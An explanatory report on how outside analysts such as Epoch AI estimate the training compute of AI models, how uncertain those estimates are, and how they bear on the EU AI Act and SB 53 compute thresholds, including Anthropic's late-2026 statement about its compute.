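- Operation counting: 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens = 3.8e25 FLOP

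The hardware estimate is 19% higher, and attention accounts for part of the difference. NVIDIA counts 2.65e12 FLOP per token for this model instead of 2.43e12, which would raise the second result to 4.1e25. The chip-hours may also include time lost to interruptions. If 90% of them were productive, the hardware method would give 4.05e25, within 2% of the result from NVIDIA's count.

### How far agreement between the methods can be trusted

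The guide applied both methods to a few models that had enough published detail, and the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7. *BYOD* (Kuiper and Bagheri, 2026) made a similar comparison for two more language models. For LLaDA, the operation count and an assumed utilization of 40% implied 77,519 chip-hours, but its developers reported 130,000, or 1.7 times as many. The two methods would agree if utilization were 23.9%.

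For Fast-dLLM v2, the prediction was 123 chip-hours, but the reported figure was 768, or 6.2 times the prediction. Low utilization may explain only part of this gap. Training processes a clean copy and a corrupted copy of each text together, so the simple operation count probably misses some of the work. A large gap therefore doesn't show which method is wrong.

Good agreement on well-documented models is also weak evidence that estimates for secretive developers' models are accurate. The comparison is possible only when a developer has published the model's size, data, chips and training time. It tests the formulas and the assumed utilization, but when a developer discloses little, the larger uncertainty is usually in the inputs. If a news report gives twice the real number of chips, the hardware estimate will be twice what it should be, even if the method worked well for Llama.

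Even for well-documented models, the two methods may not be independent. Developers usually calculate MFU by counting operations and dividing by the training time and the chips' peak speed. Multiplying that MFU by the same time and peak speed just recovers their operation count. The close match for Beam shows that its report accounts for time fairly consistently, but not that the number of tokens or parameters is correct. Using an assumed utilization, as the guide does for ImageGPT, provides a more independent check but with a larger possible error.

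### When the hardware is unknown

If a paper doesn't name its chips, the developer may offer a clue, since Google, for example, tends to use its own TPUs. Otherwise, the guide suggests the most common hardware in papers from the same year, or an average speed. Its table of yearly averages draws on 35 publications:

| Year | Average FP32 peak, TFLOP/s | Average FP16 peak, TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1.58 | – |
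| 2015 | 4.96 | 9.43 |
| 2017 | 5.82 | 18.7 |
| 2018 | 9.37 | 110 |
| 2019 | 67.9 | 420 |
| 2020 | 58.1 | 420 |
| 2021 | 64.7 | 366 |

The FP16 averages from 2019 onwards are too high for single chips. The V100 peaked at 125 TFLOP/s and the A100, released in 2020, at 312. The figure of 420 TFLOP/s matches the speed Google advertised for a board of four TPU v3 chips, so the table probably mixes figures for boards and single chips. Using 420 for a run on V100s would make the estimate 3.4 times too high.

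OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size, training data, chips or training time. Epoch estimated its training compute at 2e25 FLOP by roughly working out the hardware and duration from second-hand reports, and grades the estimate Speculative, its least certain category. On A100s at one-third utilization, that much compute would take about 2.2 million chip-days, such as 25,000 chips running for 89 days. Errors in these inputs multiply, so if the assumed number of chips, training time and utilization were each 50% too high, the estimate would be about 3.4 times the true value.

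## Error ranges, missing models and legal thresholds

Epoch AI grades its GPT-4 estimate "Speculative", the lowest of its three grades. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, each grade has stood for a 90% confidence interval since 19 June 2024, so the true value should fall within the stated range nine times out of ten.

| Grade | 90% range | Range for an estimate of 2e25 FLOP | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|---|
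| Confident | 3x either way | 6.7e24 to 6e25 | Published details, or only utilization assumed |
| Likely | 10x either way | 2e24 to 2e26 | A further detail missing, such as the number format |
| Speculative | 31x either way | 6.5e23 to 6.2e26 | Training time or hardware pieced together from second-hand reports |

Epoch AI grades a compute figure as Confident if it comes from the developer or if estimating it requires no assumptions. It also allows an assumed utilization in this grade, which seems reasonable, since even for Beam's pretraining the usual assumption gave an estimate too high by a factor of only about 2. MedBERT's number format is unreported, which could change its estimate by a factor of 4, enough to move it to Likely. Speculative estimates may rest on leaks, or on a developer's vague statement that training took "months" or used "trillions" of data points.

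Each record has a single grade for compute, parameters and dataset size, based on the most uncertain of the three and ignoring blank fields. If a developer announces its compute but Epoch has to guess the dataset size, the record may be graded Speculative even though the compute figure is exact. Anyone who needs only the compute figure should therefore read the record's notes as well as its grade.

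### Estimates from benchmark scores

When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch can estimate compute from the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability. For each benchmark, it fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the scores of models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the new model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks.

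Suppose the curve for one benchmark is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × (log₁₀ compute − 24)))

On this invented curve, an increase in score from 50% to 52% raises the compute estimate by 10%, from 1e24 to 1.1e24 FLOP. An increase from 95% to 97% raises it by more than 80%, from 3.0e25 to 5.5e25 FLOP. Benchmarks that models have nearly solved therefore give poor estimates of compute.

Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the remaining models. On average, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2.

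| Model left out | True FLOP | Estimated FLOP | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0e24 | 4.6e24 | 4.6x too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0e24 | 3.4e24 | 1.1x too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9e24 | 1.5e25 | 1.9x too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8e25 | 2.6e25 | 1.5x too low |
| Whole Llama 3 family: smallest model | 7.2e23 | 3.5e23 | 2.1x too low |
| Whole Llama 3 family: middle model | 6.3e24 | 2.0e25 | 3.2x too high |
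| Whole Llama 3 family: largest model | 3.8e25 | 4.6e25 | 1.2x too high |

In two of the seven tests, the estimate was above 1e25 FLOP when the true figure was below it.

The method works only if the new model turns compute into performance about as efficiently as the models used to fit the curve. If better training techniques let a model reach the same score with a third of the compute, the estimate will be three times too high. For leading models of 2024, Epoch fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It didn't use the method for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later and probably benefited from further progress. It also excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because they use extra computation when answering, which may change how scores relate to training compute.

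Studies of how performance depends on compute have to leave out these estimates, because Epoch derived them by assuming such a relationship. Including them would make the relationship look stronger than the evidence supports. Researchers can filter them out using the database's field for the estimation method.

### Missing models

*AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) reports that about half of the notable models in Our World in Data's chart of training compute have no estimate. The missing models are mostly the most advanced ones. In a timeline of leading models, Ritchie and colleagues found no compute figures reported by the companies, and almost every model from the past year lacked even a rough outside estimate. Benchmark scores are little help in estimating the missing figures, because recent leading models are mostly reasoning models and are more efficient than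 the ones Epoch used to fit its curves.

*AI leaders say they want transparency* (Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler, 2026) argues that the companies should have to publish these figures, which they already track. Without them, outsiders can't tell how much of AI's progress comes from more compute and how much from better methods. Progress that depends on compute could slow when chip factories or power supplies can't keep up. Progress from better methods doesn't face the same limits, so it could leave governments less time to react.

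### What the error ranges mean at a threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute is above 1e25 FLOP. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that developers have to notify the European Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting this threshold. California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced models, has a threshold of 1e26 FLOP.

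Epoch doesn't publish the chance that a model is above a threshold, but its grades imply one if the errors are lognormal. This means that the logarithm of the true value follows a bell curve centred on the logarithm of the estimate. In a bell curve, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre, so an estimate's distance above the threshold, in standard deviations, is:

1.645 × log(estimate / threshold) / log(range factor)

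A Confident estimate of 2e25 FLOP is 1.645 × log 2 / log 3 = 1.04 standard deviations above a threshold of 1e25 FLOP on a log scale, which corresponds to an 85% chance that the model's true training compute is above the threshold.

| Estimate | Confident | Likely | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5e24 | 15% | 31% | 37% |
| 1e25 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2e25 | 85% | 69% | 63% |
| 5e25 | 99% | 87% | 78% |

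So a model with a Speculative estimate of twice the threshold is only modestly more likely than not to be above it. To be 95% sure that a model is above 1e25, an outsider would need an estimate of 3e25 if it is Confident, 1e26 if Likely and 3.1e26 if Speculative. The real chances of being above the threshold are probably somewhat lower than those in the table, because very large training runs are rarer than smaller ones.

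### How the European Commission counts

Developers need a more exact estimate for their own models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an annex on estimating training compute. It describes the same two methods that Epoch uses and lets developers choose between them. Like Epoch, the Commission counts all operations equally regardless of number format, and it excludes recomputation.

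| | Commission | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Order of methods | Either | Operation counting first |
| Accepted error | 30% of the reported estimate | 3x, 10x or 31x, depending on the grade |
| Pretrained models used as a starting point | Included | Included |
| Generating synthetic training data | Included unless the data are public | Excluded |
| Training a larger model to teach this one | Excluded | Excluded |
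| Training reward models | Excluded | Excluded |

Synthetic data are training data that an AI model has generated. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. A model with the same ratio and 8.5e24 FLOP of pretraining would be below the EU threshold by Epoch's count, but above it by the Commission's, at 1.06e25 FLOP.

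The Commission's 30% margin is much stricter than any of Epoch's grades. A developer that reports 2e25 FLOP should be confident that the true figure is between 1.4e25 and 2.6e25. This is realistic for a company with its own training records, but not for an outsider who has to guess utilization. In one example, the Commission assumes 50% utilization for a model trained for 370,000 hours on H100 chips and gets 6.5e23 FLOP. At 30% utilization, the bottom of Epoch's typical range, the result would be 4.0e23, which is outside the Commission's margin.

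The annex also gives a mistaken condition for using the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. The Commission limits the formula to dense models (those that use all their parameters for every token) that are large enough for attention over long contexts to take negligible compute. To count as large enough, a model must have many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. The test should use the model's width instead of its number of parameters. A model with a billion parameters would pass the Commission's test even with a context of a billion tokens. But if its width were 2,048, attention would take as much compute as the parameters at a context of about 25,000 tokens, even when each token draws only on earlier ones.

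### How many models are above the thresholds

By about mid-2025, Epoch had identified 33 models that it believed used at least 1e25 FLOP, and 22 more that probably used less but might not have. Only two had estimates above 1e26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6e26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5e26.

Many of the 33 models are uncertain cases. Eight have no numerical estimate, and nine of the other 25 have estimates less than twice the threshold. For video generators such as OpenAI's Sora, Epoch compared the video quality with that of Meta's Movie Gen, which was trained with slightly less than 1e25 FLOP, and considered how much hardware each developer had.

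Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of notable models above 1e26 FLOP. Epoch first projected the size of the largest training run from spending on chips, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumed that other models' compute, relative to the largest, would be distributed roughly as in the past, with some adjustment for how many developers stay near the frontier.

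| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 1e26 by the start of 2027 | Models above 1e26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

These figures leave out some models that a regulator might count. Epoch counts a model and its further-trained versions only once, as with DeepSeek-V3 and R1. It also leaves out models it doesn't consider notable, which matters more for lower thresholds. At the time, Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 1e23 FLOP, but considered only 156 of them notable.

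Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 1e25 and 45 to 148 above 1e26 by the end of 2028. The forecast is based mainly on Epoch's data and shares its gaps, so it does not independently support Epoch's projection. Both forecasts imply that a fixed threshold will cover many more models every year. Regulators would then have to oversee all of them or keep raising the threshold.

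### Weaknesses of compute thresholds

Raising the threshold may not be enough if compute becomes a poorer guide to what models can do. In 2025, Epoch AI made this argument in an essay with policy writers from Google DeepMind. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training compute, and more of it fairly reliably produced a more capable model. Three developments have weakened that link:

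- **Post-training**, the training that follows pretraining, can improve a model a great deal for little compute. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, while o1 scored 77%. Epoch thinks o1 was probably GPT-4o with additional training that took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining.
- **Distillation** trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT for 3% of the training compute. Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from the much larger Behemoth, but the usual count for the smaller models leaves out Behemoth's training.
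- **Synthetic data and reward models** take compute that most counting rules exclude at least in part. A reward model scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning, so its quality affects what that model learns.

The o1 example somewhat overstates the effect of training, because o1 also uses more computation on each answer. This is also a problem for thresholds based on training compute, because a model's abilities depend partly on how much computation it can use on each answer and which tools it can use, and training compute doesn't measure either of these.

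Epoch and its co-writers still see good reasons to keep compute thresholds. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts, auditors can check it afterwards, and the figure is comparable between companies. The most capable models will probably still be among those trained with the most compute, so a threshold can help regulators decide which models to examine, even if it doesn't measure how dangerous each one is. The essay suggests combining compute with tests of what models can do, and perhaps regulating companies or particular uses of AI as well as individual models.

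### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. He said most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 1e26 FLOP, and many used considerably less. Anthropic published data on how its pretraining had improved since 2023 at almost the same time, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

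McCandlish gave no figures for individual models and didn't explain how Anthropic had counted. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, a later reply stated that the total includes post-training and reinforcement learning. It is unclear whether the total also includes synthetic data. If Anthropic distilled any of these models from a larger one, the total may also leave out the larger model's training.

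The disclosure doesn't show whether Epoch's estimates are accurate. Epoch's list of models above 1e25 includes no Claude models from 2026. The newest Claude models on the list are Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, both from 2025, with Speculative estimates of 1.5e26 and 5e25. McCandlish's statement doesn't cover either model.

An earlier disclosure was more useful because it concerned a specific model. In early 2025, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 1e26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note quoted on Simon Willison's blog. Epoch used the cost to estimate the model's training compute at between 1.1e25 and 1.0e26 FLOP. That range is far narrower than a Speculative grade would allow, and all of it is above the EU threshold.

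One outsider did have an estimate to revise. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 series used about 3e26 FLOP. After the disclosure, Nesov lowered the guess from 650 billion active parameters to about 450 billion, and from 120 training tokens per active parameter to 60:

- Before: 6 × 650 billion × (120 × 650 billion) = 3.0e26 FLOP
- After: 6 × 450 billion × (60 × 450 billion) = 7.3e25 FLOP

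The new guess is about a quarter of the old one. Nesov chose its inputs to fit McCandlish's statement, and many other combinations would fit equally well. Nesov also pointed out that the word "most" allows Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to be above 1e26.

McCandlish also concluded that a threshold of 1e26 FLOP on its own may miss some highly capable models, because recent improvements have come largely from better algorithms, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called 1e26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 1e25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently, though it can't see their figures. The change would bring more Claude models under regulation, which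 implies that some used between 1e25 and 1e26 FLOP.
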